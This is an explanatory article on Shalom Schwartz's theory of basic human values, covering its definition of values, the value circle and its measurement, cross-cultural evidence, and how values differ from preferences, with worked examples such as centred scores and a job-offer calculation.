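# Schwartz's Theory of Basic Human Values: Guiding Principles, Passing Preferences and Respect by AI Assistants

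## What does Schwartz mean by a basic value?

The theory of basic human values is a social psychology theory about what people treat as important in their lives. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, developed it from the late 1980s onwards. He names ten broad values, including security, achievement and benevolence, and arranges them in a circle with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, calls the theory the most widely used account of values in psychology.

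In ordinary speech, "value" can mean a price, a merit or a moral conviction. Schwartz's theory concerns values in the plural, the broad goals and ideals that people consider important. Most psychologists now distinguish these from value in the singular, a quality that an object has or that somebody attributes to it.

Many things that people want are not basic values. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) says that security and independence are values, while thirst and a preference for blue ties are not. He does not explain why the last two don't qualify, but the reasons are fairly easy to infer. Thirst moves people to act and occurs in every kind of situation, but it is a bodily state and involves no belief about what is worth having. The preference for blue ties may well involve a belief (that blue looks better), and it guides choices,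 but it applies only to ties, and hardly anyone would weigh it against loyalty or freedom when deciding how to live.

### What Schwartz took from Kluckhohn and Rokeach

Schwartz took much of this conception from earlier scholars. In 1951 the American anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn defined a value as a conception "of the desirable" that influences which means and ends people select, and the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society reproduces his definition. The important word is "desirable", as opposed to "desired". In *Values*, an older encyclopedia article, Williams and Albert explain the desirable as what we ought to desire. A dieter who wants cake but thinks he shouldn't want it desires the cake without finding it desirable.

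Williams and Albert also note, as a drawback, that Kluckhohn's definition excludes purely hedonic values. Schwartz still calls values "conceptions of the desirable" in a 1999 definition quoted by Steinert, but he includes hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure for oneself, among his ten values. So "desirable" must mean something weaker for Schwartz than for Kluckhohn, roughly a goal that the person regards as worth pursuing, whether or not duty is involved.

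The closer model was the American psychologist Milton Rokeach, who in his 1973 book described values as "enduring beliefs" that one way of acting, or one end state of life, is preferable to its opposite. Rokeach listed 18 terminal values, which are end states such as self-respect, and 18 instrumental values, which are ways of behaving such as politeness. He asked people to rank each set from most to least important.

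Schwartz kept the ideas that values are beliefs and that each person orders them by importance, but he dropped the division between end states and conduct. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter written for the European Social Survey, he reports finding "neither conceptual nor empirical support" for counting modes of conduct as values alongside goals. Politeness stays on his list, but as something people aim at. The questionnaire he describes in 1994 still reflects the old division, with 30 values given as nouns and 26 as adjectives. He also had people rate values one at a time instead of ranking them as Rokeach did, which did not allow ties. This affects the concept itself because, as Schwartz pointed out to Steinert, two or more values can be equally important to the same person.

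Schwartz's larger disagreement with Rokeach was about where a list of values should come from. Rokeach had condensed his list from the literature, interviews in Michigan and words for personality traits, and he doubted that anyone could usefully reduce it further. Schwartz wanted a theory of the kinds of value, and he looked for it in the problems that every person and every society has to solve.

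### The definition and its six features

In the 1994 paper, Schwartz defines values as "desirable transsituational goals, varying in importance", which serve as guiding principles for a person or other social entity, such as a group. "Transsituational" means applying across many situations. He calls a value "basic" when it is relevant in virtually all situations.

Schwartz accompanies the definition with a list of formal features. The 1994 paper has five. By 2012 Schwartz was listing six, which he repeated in a short summary for a research blog in 2022. Steinert counts seven. The differences are mostly in how the features are counted, but Schwartz's sixth feature adds the idea, missing from the 1994 list, that people act on trade-offs among several values at once.

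The list begins with the claim that a value is a belief bound up with feeling. People who care about independence get agitated when somebody threatens it and despair when they cannot protect it. An old man whose children take away his car keys may agree that his eyesight is too poor for driving and still be furious for a week.

Values also refer to desirable goals that motivate action. Someone who values helpfulness might give up a Saturday to carry a neighbour's sofa. These goals are very general. On Schwartz's view, a narrower aim such as finishing a marathon would express a value, perhaps achievement, in one domain of life. The psychologist Kurt Lewin, whom Steinert quotes, held that people do not try to "reach" a value such as fairness. Fairness guides what they do, and their goals are the concrete things they then pursue. Lewin had a point, since nobody completes honesty the way they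 complete a marathon. But Schwartz accepts much of this when he calls values "guiding principles", and the dispute may be mostly about vocabulary.

Values also apply beyond specific actions and situations. Schwartz's examples are obedience and honesty, which can matter at work, at school, in sports, in politics, and with both relatives and strangers. A child who learns that it is wrong to lie to a teacher can see without being told that it is also wrong to lie to a grandmother.

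The fourth feature is that people use values as standards. They judge actions, policies, other people and events by whether these help or harm what they care about. If a school introduces a strict dress code, a parent who prizes order will tend to approve and one who prizes self-expression will tend to object, and both may have made up their minds before anyone mentions a principle. In the 2022 summary, Schwartz writes that the impact of values on everyday decisions is "rarely conscious", and that values come to mind mainly when an action would serve one cherished value at the expense of another. This is slightly at odds with the 1994 paper, where he describes values as "conscious goals". Both descriptions can be true if people can state their values when they stop to think but don't notice their influence on most of what they do. Steinert reads Schwartz this way.

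People also rank their values by importance. Two sisters may value both success and tradition and differ only in which comes first, so the one who puts success first takes a job abroad while the other stays near the family. Schwartz calls this ordering a person's value priorities, and he thinks it characterises an individual better than any single value could.

The last feature follows from the order and from the fact that almost anything a person does touches several values. Schwartz's example in the survey chapter is going to church, which might express a person's tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but mean giving up some pleasure, novelty and independence. Whether the person goes depends on the balance. How much each value contributes depends on its importance to the person and its relevance to the act, because a value with no bearing on the choice is unlikely to become active.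 Schwartz adds in 2022 that people can and do pursue competing values, but through different acts and at different times, as someone might by going dancing on Saturday night and to church on Sunday morning.

### Whose idea of the desirable?

"Desirable" here means desirable to the person who holds the value. Schwartz describes what people treat as important, not whether they are right to do so. Power, which he defines partly as dominance over other people, is one of his ten values. Someone who puts power above everything else has a basic value in the same sense as someone who lives for social justice.

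In Schwartz's theory, each person has their own ranking of values, and researchers discover it by asking. His questionnaire even lets respondents say that a value is opposed to their own. *Personal values in human life* (Sagiv, Roccas and colleagues, 2017), a review that Schwartz co-wrote, describes personal values as subjective, a matter of what people think and state about themselves. By contrast, the German philosopher Max Scheler, whom Steinert counts among the forerunners of the psychology of values, ranked kinds of value from the sensual at the bottom to the holy at the top, and took the ranking to be the same for everyone.

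If a survey finds that most people rate benevolence above power, we learn what people value, but we still need an ethical argument to conclude that benevolence is better than power.

### Attitudes, norms, traits and needs

Schwartz uses the formal features to separate values from several neighbours that everyday language runs together.

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of some particular thing, such as a politician, a tax or a brand of coffee. Values are more abstract. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, adds that values form a hierarchy of importance and attitudes do not. *Social Values and Norms*, another encyclopedia article, describes an attitude as a bundle of beliefs about one object or situation, and a value as a single belief about what is desirable. The same article mentions that some researchers have classed values as a type of attitude, understandably, since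 both are evaluations. The reason to keep them separate is that not every attitude derives from a value. The article's example is how someone feels about skiing.

One attitude can also come from quite different values. In the survey chapter, Schwartz gives the example of people who choose protecting free speech as their country's most important goal. Most of them presumably value openness and tolerance, but an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears government control might make the same choice. A researcher who inferred values from this answer alone would mistakenly attribute the same values to both.

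Norms are rules about what particular people should do in given circumstances. Williams and Albert contrast the value of equality with the rule that a teacher must not show favouritism in grading. Equality underlies many other rules, including ones between husband and wife, and the grading rule may rest on honesty and humanitarianism as well as equality. They admit that the boundary blurs. A norm stripped of enough detail becomes very like a value. "Be honest", for example, has the form of a rule but gives no real guidance until somebody decides what counts as honest in the case at hand. Since Schwartz's own list includes "honest" and "obedient", the difference between values and norms is better thought of as a matter of degree.

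Traits are lasting tendencies to think, feel and act in certain ways, while values concern what a person finds important. A timid man can value daring, and may be unhappy because he does. Steinert's test is that people appeal to values to justify what they did and to traits only to explain it. "I shouted because I'm short-tempered" is an explanation, whereas "I told her because she deserved the truth" is meant as a justification.

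Needs are the hardest to distinguish from values, because Schwartz thinks values grow out of them. He traces his ten values to three requirements of human life: the needs of people as biological organisms, the demands of coordinating with others, and the conditions for groups to survive and function. Values are the goals people form from these requirements, which they can put into words and discuss with one another. Thirst is therefore a need but not a value. Security is a value, even though it partly answers to bodily needs, because people can hold it up as a goal, argue about it and rank it against freedom. Values can also create needs. Williams and Albert observe that a person with a strong sense of duty can come to need relief from the pangs of not having done it.

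### Three claims inside "transsituational"

The theory relies heavily on the idea that values are "transsituational", meaning that they extend across situations. The word can refer to at least three different claims, and evidence for any one of them does little to support the others.

The most modest claim is that a person can apply a value in many situations. For honesty, this requires only that the question "would that be honest?" makes sense to the person at work, at home and in a card game. It is hard to see how this could be false of goals as broad as Schwartz's, though "virtually all situations" overstates it a little. National security, one of the specific values on his questionnaire, seldom comes up in everyday situations such as a family meal. The broad value it belongs to, security, applies more widely because it also covers the safety of oneself and one's relationships.

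A stronger claim is that a value keeps its importance from one situation to the next. Steinert, who thanks Schwartz for urging more precision on this point, writes that a value will be important in every situation that has implications for it. Steinert also allows that a value can be more or less important depending on how relevant it is to the situation, and credits the psychologist Gregory Maio with the idea that values are tendencies that vary within a range. Both statements can be true, but only if "important" in the first means important enough to count, which is a much weaker claim than equal importance in every situation.

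Schwartz relies on this kind of steadiness when he criticises other surveys. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart asked respondents which goals their country should pursue, and used the answers to sort them into materialists, who put economic and physical security first, and postmaterialists, who put self-expression and quality of life first. Schwartz cites work from 1999 by Clarke and colleagues, who replaced the option "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" and found that the number of people in each category changed substantially. The jobs option produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices option produced more when inflation was high. Schwartz concludes that questions tied so closely to circumstances cannot measure basic values. This is a good argument against the questions, but it assumes that people have steadier values which could be measured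 with better ones. Schwartz does not expect people's priorities to stay fixed for life, however. *Basic Human Values* describes how people in jobs with freedom of choice come to care more about self-direction and less about conformity.

The remaining claim, implied by the phrase "guiding principles", is that values influence people's judgments and actions. It could be false even if the other two claims were true. Schwartz expects a value to influence action only where it is relevant and important to the person. The 1994 paper describes values as standards for "judging and justifying action", and people can justify an action long after they have done it.

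An accountant might be scrupulous with her clients' books but not entirely truthful with her mother. Honesty may matter less to her at home, which would mean its importance changes with the situation. Or it may matter just as much there but fail to guide what she does. Someone who only watched her behave could not tell which.

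## Which values does the theory name, and how are they related and measured?

A psychologist who wanted to find out whether honesty matters less to the accountant at home than at work would have to ask her about her other values as well as honesty, because Schwartz treats a value's importance as relative to that of the others. The psychologist would need a list of values and a way of asking about them. Schwartz developed the two together and revised his theory in response to his survey results.

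### From three requirements to ten values

Each of the ten values comes from one or more of the three requirements described earlier: biological needs, coordination with other people, and the survival of groups. In the 1994 paper, Schwartz derives conformity from coordination and group survival. Both break down if people act on every impulse that might hurt somebody, so people come to value restraint. Self-direction comes partly from the individual's need to master things and partly from the need for some independence in dealing with others.

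Schwartz thinks that universalism, unlike the other values, emerges only when people meet outsiders, realise that their group depends on other groups, and notice that natural resources are scarce. A small group that never met outsiders might have plenty of benevolence but hardly any universalism.

The rows of this table follow the order of the value circle, so the last value is a neighbour of the first.

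| Value | Central goal | Requirements behind it | Sample items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Biological needs, coordination | Creativity, freedom |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Biological needs | Daring, a varied life |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Biological needs | Enjoying life |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Coordination, group survival | Ambitious, capable |
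| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Coordination, group survival | Wealth, authority |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | All three | National security, social order |
| Conformity | Holding back from what would upset others or break social rules | Coordination, group survival | Politeness, obedient |
| Tradition | Respecting and keeping the customs of one's culture or religion | Group survival | Devout, humble |
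| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one is close to | All three | Helpful, forgiving |
| Universalism | Understanding and protecting all people, and nature | Biological needs, group survival | Equality, social justice |

The derivation makes the list plausible, but it doesn't explain why there are ten values rather than eight or fourteen. Schwartz considered an eleventh, spirituality, which would have covered goals such as inner harmony and meaning in life. He doubted that it followed from the three requirements and used the data to decide whether to include it. Spirituality formed a separate group in only 42% of his samples, even after he relaxed the test, so he left it out.

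He also invited local researchers to add any values they thought he had missed. They did so in 19 samples, and nearly all the additions fell within one of the ten values (chastity grouped with tradition, for example). The exception was four good-citizenship values, which formed a separate group among Polish teachers but not among Polish students. The case for the list therefore depends more on the surveys than on the derivation.

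### Building the circle

Schwartz works out which values conflict and which are compatible by looking at what happens when people act on them. A lawyer who works every evening to make partner will not be much help to a friend going through a divorce, so achievement tends to obstruct benevolence. Keeping to inherited customs leaves less room for novelty, so tradition obstructs stimulation. Other values are compatible. Taking food to a bereaved neighbour is kind and, in many places, expected, so it serves both benevolence and conformity.

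Placing compatible values side by side and conflicting ones far apart produces a circle in which neighbours share a motive. Power and achievement both involve social superiority and esteem. Achievement and hedonism share a focus on one's own satisfaction, and hedonism and stimulation share a liking for pleasant excitement. Stimulation and self-direction both involve an interest in novelty and mastery. Self-direction and universalism both involve trusting one's own judgment and being comfortable with diversity. Universalism and benevolence share a concern for others that goes beyond selfish interests.

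Benevolence borders on conformity and tradition on its other side, and these also help hold close groups together. Schwartz put conformity and tradition in a single wedge, with tradition on the outside, because both subordinate the self to what others expect. He had arranged them differently at first, but early results contradicted him. Conformity, tradition and security all involve a wish for order and certainty. The circle closes with security next to power, since both involve a wish to prevent threats by controlling relationships and resources.

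Schwartz sums up the oppositions in two dimensions. One runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). The other runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

Schwartz later also divided the same circle along its diagonals. One diagonal contrasts values with a personal focus (openness and self-enhancement) with values with a social focus (conservation and self-transcendence). The other contrasts growth with self-protection. Growth values (openness and self-transcendence) motivate people more when they are free of anxiety, while self-protection values (conservation and self-enhancement) help them ward off threats. This second contrast has been the most problematic part of the theory.

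All of these divisions are conveniences, because Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, describes the circle as a continuum in which values blend into one another. The theory predicts the order of the values but not the distances between them. It also predicts how the whole circle relates to other variables. For example, religious people tend to care more than others about tradition, and the link between religiosity and each value usually weakens step by step in both directions round the circle from tradition to hedonism. The conflicts between values are only tendencies, and a good family doctor may need plenty of both achievement and benevolence.

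### From ten values to nineteen

If the borders are arbitrary, researchers can draw more of them. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided the same circle into 19 narrower values. They split universalism into concern for equality and justice, protection of nature, and tolerance. Five other values each became two:

- self-direction of thought and of action
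- power over people and through resources
- personal and societal security
- conformity to rules and to other people's feelings
- benevolence as caring and as dependability

Schwartz and colleagues left stimulation, hedonism, achievement and tradition undivided, and added two values, face and humility. Face, the wish to protect one's public image, lies between power and security. Humility lies between conservation and self-transcendence. Schwartz had previously measured it as part of tradition, although his definition of tradition didn't mention it.

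The finer division is useful because a broad value can hide differences. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues describe, people who cared about societal security were more likely to think that immigration had bad consequences, but caring about personal security made no such difference. Measuring security as one value would have hidden that these people were worried about social order rather than their own safety. Researchers who don't need the detail can combine the 19 values into the ten, or into the four larger groups.

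### Asking people what they value

The original questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, lists 56 or 57 abstract values, each with a short explanation in brackets. People rate each value as a guiding principle in their life, on a scale from −1 (opposed to their values) through 0 (not important) and 3 (important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Before rating a list, they read through it and choose the most and least important values as reference points for the rest. Most points on the scale are for degrees of importance because people consider most values at least somewhat important.

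The survey works less well with adolescents and people with little schooling, who may never have put their values into abstract words. Schwartz therefore developed the Portrait Values Questionnaires, which do not mention values. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate on a six-point scale how much that person is like them. One portrait in *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him" and represents self-direction.

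Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, explain that the question is worded so that respondents compare the person in the portrait with themselves, not the other way round. This keeps respondents' attention on the one thing they know about the person, what he or she cares about. If they started from themselves, they might think of their job or their looks.

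Schwartz's four questionnaires differ considerably in length and quality. The last column gives Cronbach's alpha, averaged over the ten values. Alpha measures how well answers to items about the same value agree, and a perfect score is 1.

| Questionnaire | Items | What people rate | Average reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 57 | Abstract values | 0.61 |
| PVQ-40 | 40 | Two-sentence portraits | 0.64 |
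| PVQ-21 (European Social Survey) | 21 | Two-sentence portraits | 0.57 |
| PVQ-RR (for the 19 values) | 57 | One-sentence portraits | 0.77 |

The older figures are low partly because Schwartz chose varied items to cover the whole breadth of each value, and varied items correlate less with one another. The drawback is that some items also measure an adjacent value.

None of the questionnaires mentions a setting such as work or family, because Schwartz wants to measure people's general priorities. He accepts that priorities in particular situations may vary around the general ones, and researchers can change the instructions to ask about a single context.

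### Why researchers centre the scores

Some people give high ratings to everything and others are sparing with them. To remove this difference, researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of his or her ratings:

centred score = rating of the value − the person's mean rating

Suppose that Marta and Tom rate four values on the scale from −1 to 7. (In practice the mean covers all the items.)

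| | Marta's rating | Tom's rating | Marta, centred | Tom, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 7 | 5 | +2 | +2 |
| Benevolence | 6 | 4 | +1 | +1 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Power | 2 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Mean | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Judged by the raw ratings, Marta cares more about security than Tom does, and as much as he cares about self-direction, his favourite value. After centring, their priorities are identical. Schwartz prefers relative scores for studying how values relate to attitudes and behaviour because he thinks people act on trade-offs. If someone has to choose between security and self-direction, the choice depends on which value they rate higher and by how much.

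Centring has two drawbacks. Marta may really care more than Tom about everything, and centring would then remove a true difference along with the false ones. Also, because centred scores always add up to zero, a high score on one value forces others down. If people's ratings of ten values were uncorrelated and varied equally, centring alone would produce a correlation of about −0.11 between any two. This is awkward for a theory about conflicting values, because some of the conflict in centred data comes from the arithmetic.

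### How well the circle fits across countries

Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere experience conflict between openness and conservation, and between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. The early evidence came from surveys he and his collaborators conducted between 1988 and 1993, which covered 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries. Most samples were schoolteachers or university students, and Schwartz notes that the test covers only literate cultures.

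For each sample, Schwartz calculated the correlation between the ratings of every pair of items, and a computer program used the correlations to plot the items as points on a map. If people who rate "an exciting life" highly also tend to rate "a varied life" highly, the two points are close together. Judges then looked for regions containing the items for each value. A region counted if at least 70% of its items belonged to that value. To compare the order of the regions with the theory, Schwartz counted how many swaps of neighbouring regions it would take to produce the predicted order.

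The opposition between openness and conservation appeared in 96 of the 97 samples, and the one between self-enhancement and self-transcendence in 94. All ten values had separate regions in only 29% of samples, but in 84% every value either had its own region or shared one only with a predicted neighbour. Ten samples had exactly the predicted order, and the median sample needed 1.7 swaps to match it. The match was significantly better than chance in all but one sample. Schwartz concluded that the two dimensions are very nearly universal but the exact order of the ten values is not. He also found a somewhat better match in Western samples than in those from the Far East and South America.

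The evidence has since grown. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) draws on findings from 82 countries and reports that average priorities are surprisingly similar across most societies. *The Structural Organization of Human Values* (Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz, 2011) found support for the circle in 71 nationally representative samples from 32 countries in the European Social Survey. This partly answers the objection that teachers and students don't represent the wider population.

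Schwartz and colleagues tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. In 80% of the samples, at least 17 of the 19 values had their own region. Benevolence and universalism were in the reverse of the theory's order in all 15 samples, though tolerance was a partial exception in three. The researchers had removed nine of the 57 items after seeing how they performed, which partly explains why the values separated so clearly.

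Schwartz and Cieciuch then used a revised questionnaire with 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. In the combined data, all 19 values fell in exactly the predicted order. They also compared each group's map with the combined one. All 49 groups matched on one dimension and 40 on the other, where Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly differed. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism tended to be the most important values, and power the least.

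The same study found that the items related to the values in much the same way in every group, apart from some trouble with self-enhancement. But people from different groups who hold a value equally strongly might still rate its items differently. Researchers can therefore compare the order of values across countries, or how values relate to other things, but they shouldn't conclude from average scores that, for example, Greeks care more about security than Swedes.

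### Is the circle inside a single person?

These maps use correlations across people. Compared with others, people who rate tradition highly tend to rate stimulation low. Schwartz's explanation, however, is about conflicts that each individual faces, and a pattern across a population may not hold for each of its members. If the explanation is right, one person's ratings should rise and fall smoothly around the circle. For example, someone who rates universalism highest should rate benevolence and self-direction nearly as high, and power near the bottom.

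Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2017), in *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?*, tested this on five samples, including a representative British one, a general sample from the United States, and students in Britain and Iran. They used a technique called unfolding, which puts people and values on the same map and places each person closest to the values they rate highest. The technique does not assume a circle, but the values formed clear circles in all five samples, largely in the predicted order, and the maps represented most individuals well.

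This supports Schwartz's explanation much more strongly than another set of correlations would have, but it still concerns only how a person's general ratings fit together at one sitting. Studies of daily life can test whether the same person feels the conflicts from hour to hour.

### The samples that did not fit

The most serious challenge comes from Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle's *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (2012). They objected that drawing boundaries on maps leaves too much to the researcher's judgment, and cited work showing that the mapping technique is biased towards producing circles. They used a stricter test instead. In a true circle, one value's correlations with the others should fall steadily as one moves around the circle, reach their lowest point on the opposite side and then rise again. A statistical model can check whether a table of correlations has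 this pattern without assuming the values are equally spaced.

Steinmetz and colleagues collected 318 such tables from 88 studies, covering 251,239 people in 65 countries. (The European Social Survey alone supplied 95 of the tables, and 318 is sometimes misreported as the number of studies.) The tables varied too much to combine, so the researchers sorted them into eight clusters, each made up of tables with similar correlations, and tested each cluster.

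Three clusters, with 151 of the tables, fitted the model well and had the values in nearly the right order. Two clearly failed, one with 43 tables, mostly from Eastern European countries in the European Social Survey, and the other with 36 from all over the world. In both, openness had merged with self-enhancement, and conservation with self-transcendence, so the values formed two groups instead of a circle. The other three clusters gave mixed results. In one, even opposite values had a correlation of 0.62, probably because many respondents rated everything highly.

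Tables from Eastern Europe appeared in more than one cluster, including one where the order of values was close to the prediction. The clusters are therefore not groups of countries, and they don't show that the theory fails in Eastern Europe. Steinmetz and colleagues think that the fit depends on some combination of culture, questionnaire, survey method and age, but they could not separate the effects of these factors.

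Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, offer a simpler explanation. The two groups in the failed clusters are Schwartz's personal and social values, so the missing contrast is the one between growth and protection. They measured the share of variation in people's answers that this contrast explained in 98 samples from the European Social Survey. The share ranged from 22% in Austria in 2002 to 2% in Turkey in 2008, and fell below 5% in samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine. Across countries in the same survey round, it correlated at 0.76 with social and economic development. They argue that the circle of values becomes an ellipse or even a line where the contrast nearly disappears.

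### What the theory's defenders reply

Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz had found more deviations from the circle in less developed countries, but they wrote that it fits "somewhat less well" there. Strack and Dobewall object to the word "somewhat", and they have a point, since a drop from 22% to 2% is large.

A better reply is that the measurement is at fault. The European Social Survey uses the shortest questionnaire, with about two items per value. Beierlein, Davidov and colleagues (2012), in *Testing the discriminant validity of Schwartz' Portrait Value Questionnaire items*, report that three pairs of values are too highly correlated to be told apart in some of the questionnaires, and Schwartz and Cieciuch concede that the short one separates only seven of the ten values. People's tendency to agree with whatever they read makes the measurement worse. It accounted for 32% of the variation in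 the 2008 Turkish sample, and the contrast between growth and protection was generally weakest where this tendency was strongest.

The newer questionnaire gives some support to this reply. In the study of 49 groups, Romania, Slovakia and Ukraine matched the combined map on both dimensions, and Turkey matched it on one. But these samples had 226 to 343 people, mostly young adults, and Schwartz and Cieciuch mapped centred scores, which are more likely to show oppositions. They also found that people in less developed countries distinguish less sharply between achievement and the two kinds of power. They suggest that when life is precarious, pursuing one's own interests matters more and the differences between ways of doing so matter less, which would mean that some of the misfit is real.

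Small samples may also explain poor fit. Heim, Steinmetz and colleagues (2018), in *The circular structure of values*, re-examined six Chinese samples from the 2012 meta-analysis and found that five fitted poorly. When they surveyed 10,652 Chinese students, the circle appeared, and they suspected that the earlier samples had been too small. Sample size can't explain why the Eastern European cluster failed, however, because the average table there represents about 1,700 people.

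Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, have since tested the 19 values on 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60. They found the same two main oppositions, but some of the narrower values were not where the theory places them. Both kinds of security were close to universalism, and dependability was between self-enhancement and conservation instead of near caring.

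Wang and colleagues attribute this to Chinese culture, in which they say people see their own safety as tied to everyone's and trustworthiness as necessary for success. They may be right, but the dependability items had a reliability of only 0.55, so the value may have moved partly because the questionnaire measured it badly. The map for people over 50 differed most from the rest, but that group had only 91 members, too few to say much about a generation.

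### The limits of self-report

All of this evidence is self-reported. The Schwartz Value Survey relies on people knowing their values and being able to report them. The portraits require less self-knowledge, but respondents can still flatter themselves by claiming to resemble the more admirable characters. Words can also mean different things in different places. Health, which Schwartz counted as part of security, lay far from the other security items in 45% of 255 samples.

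Another difficulty is that a circular pattern in people's ratings may not reflect how their motives are related. Someone who has never felt torn between tradition and novelty could still give answers that fit the circle, just by noticing that "respect for tradition" and "an exciting life" describe different sorts of people. A one-time questionnaire cannot distinguish this from a real conflict between values. To tell the two apart, researchers have to follow people through their days or look at what they do.

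## How does a value differ from a preference?

Watching people choose one option over another gives researchers direct evidence about their preferences but only indirect evidence about their values. In everyday speech the two words overlap (someone can value quiet or prefer it), but economists and philosophers give "preference" a fairly exact meaning.

### What economists and philosophers mean by a preference

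The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". They are evaluations because they concern what is better, not what is the case, and they are subjective because they belong to somebody. They are comparative because they require an alternative, such as another soup or no soup, whereas "good" can describe a single soup.

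In symbols, A ≻ B means that a person strictly prefers A to B, and A ∼ B means that the person is indifferent between them. Nobody can strictly prefer A to B and B to A at once, since that would make nonsense of the word. Economists usually add two stronger assumptions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C.

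If these and some technical conditions hold, economists can summarise the whole ranking with a utility function, which gives A a higher number than B exactly when the person prefers A to B. The numbers record the ranking and do not measure pleasure.

People violate both assumptions. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, doubt that anyone browsing a film streaming service has a ranking of everything on it. Failures of transitivity look worse. The usual argument against them involves a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A, pays to swap it for C, then pays to swap C for B, and finally pays to swap B for A. She ends with the stamp she started with and 30 cents less.

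The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that economists use "preference" for a total comparative evaluation, one that covers everything the person considers relevant to the choice. Ordinary usage is narrower. A man who has promised to help his sister move house might say he would prefer to stay in bed, leaving the promise out of his preference. Hausman would include it, so if the man gets up, he preferred getting up. A total evaluation can still be poorly considered and rest on a whim.

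Erik Angner argues in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that economics does not need an explicit definition of preference. Some economists go further and treat preferences as nothing more than patterns in what people choose, but choices also depend on beliefs. Someone who buys margarine because she wrongly thinks the shop has run out of butter still prefers butter.

If Hausman is right, values do not compete with preferences, because a person's values are already among the considerations that produce the preference.

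### Where values and preferences differ

The contrasts in this table are tendencies, and some are much sharper than others.

| | Basic value | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A general goal, such as security | Particular options, such as two flats |
| Breadth | Many kinds of situation | Often a single choice, sometimes far more |
| Comparison | A person can rate it on its own, but also orders it among other values | Always compares at least two things |
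| Stability | Schwartz expects slow change | Anything from a moment to a lifetime |
| Use as a standard | People judge actions, policies and one another by it | Usually settles a choice and nothing else |

Comparison is one of the areas where the distinction between values and preferences is blurred, because value priorities also rank one thing above another. Steinert reports Schwartz's comment that his account is about desirability, with preference only implicit in the hierarchy. In the 1994 paper, Schwartz objects that a ranking task demands "sharp, definitive preferences between every pair of values", when people are usually only loosely aware that their values conflict. Some pairs, such as health and social order, may seem impossible to compare because one is a personal goal and the other a social one. Value priorities are therefore something like preferences among values, except that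 some values tie and some pairs have no ranking.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how object and stability are connected. At dinner, Erna's host offers her an apple, the last piece of fruit in the basket, and she politely declines. She would have taken the apple if the basket had also held an orange. Adding an option she doesn't want reverses her choice between the apple and nothing, which violates a common rule of rational choice. But Erna isn't confused. Politeness, which Schwartz classes under conformity, may matter to her equally in both cases.

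An economist can keep the rule by describing the options in more detail, so that taking the last piece of fruit and taking one of two pieces count as different options. But each added detail makes the preference apply to fewer situations. A value such as politeness can stay the same from one dinner to the next partly because it is so vague.

Schwartz's 2012 overview of the theory contrasts values with attitudes, beliefs, norms and traits, but not with preferences. Anyone who wants to contrast values with preferences therefore has to combine his definition with other people's work on preferences. Describing the difference as one between deep values and shallow preferences draws only partly on his writing. In the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), he writes that most social scientists view values as "deeply rooted, abstract motivations", but "shallow preferences"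 is not his phrase.

### One job offer, several values

Suppose Ruth, an engineer, gets an offer to run a department in a city three hours away. The pay is much better, but the hours are longer. Her father lives ten minutes from her and has begun to struggle on his own.

Benevolence could lead Ruth to either answer. If she thinks her father mainly needs her company, she will be inclined to stay. If she thinks he needs a professional carer, whom she can't afford on her present salary, the same concern for him is a reason to go.

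In a toy calculation, achievement has a weight of 4 for Ruth and benevolence has a weight of 6. The new job scores from −2 to +2 on each value, depending on how well it would serve that value, and staying put scores zero.

| What Ruth believes | Achievement (weight 4) | Benevolence (weight 6) | Total for the new job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her father needs her company | +2 | −2 | 8 − 12 = −4 |
| Her father needs a carer she could then pay for | +2 | +1 | 8 + 6 = +14 |

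Ruth prefers to stay in one case and to go in the other, though she gives her values the same weights in both. She could change her mind twice in a week without caring any more or less about her father.

Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference like Ruth's "derived" because it rests on a more fundamental preference together with some information. Their example is a choice between two lottery tickets. You are indifferent until you learn that the left ticket is the winner, and then you want it very much. You always wanted a winning ticket, and only your information has changed.

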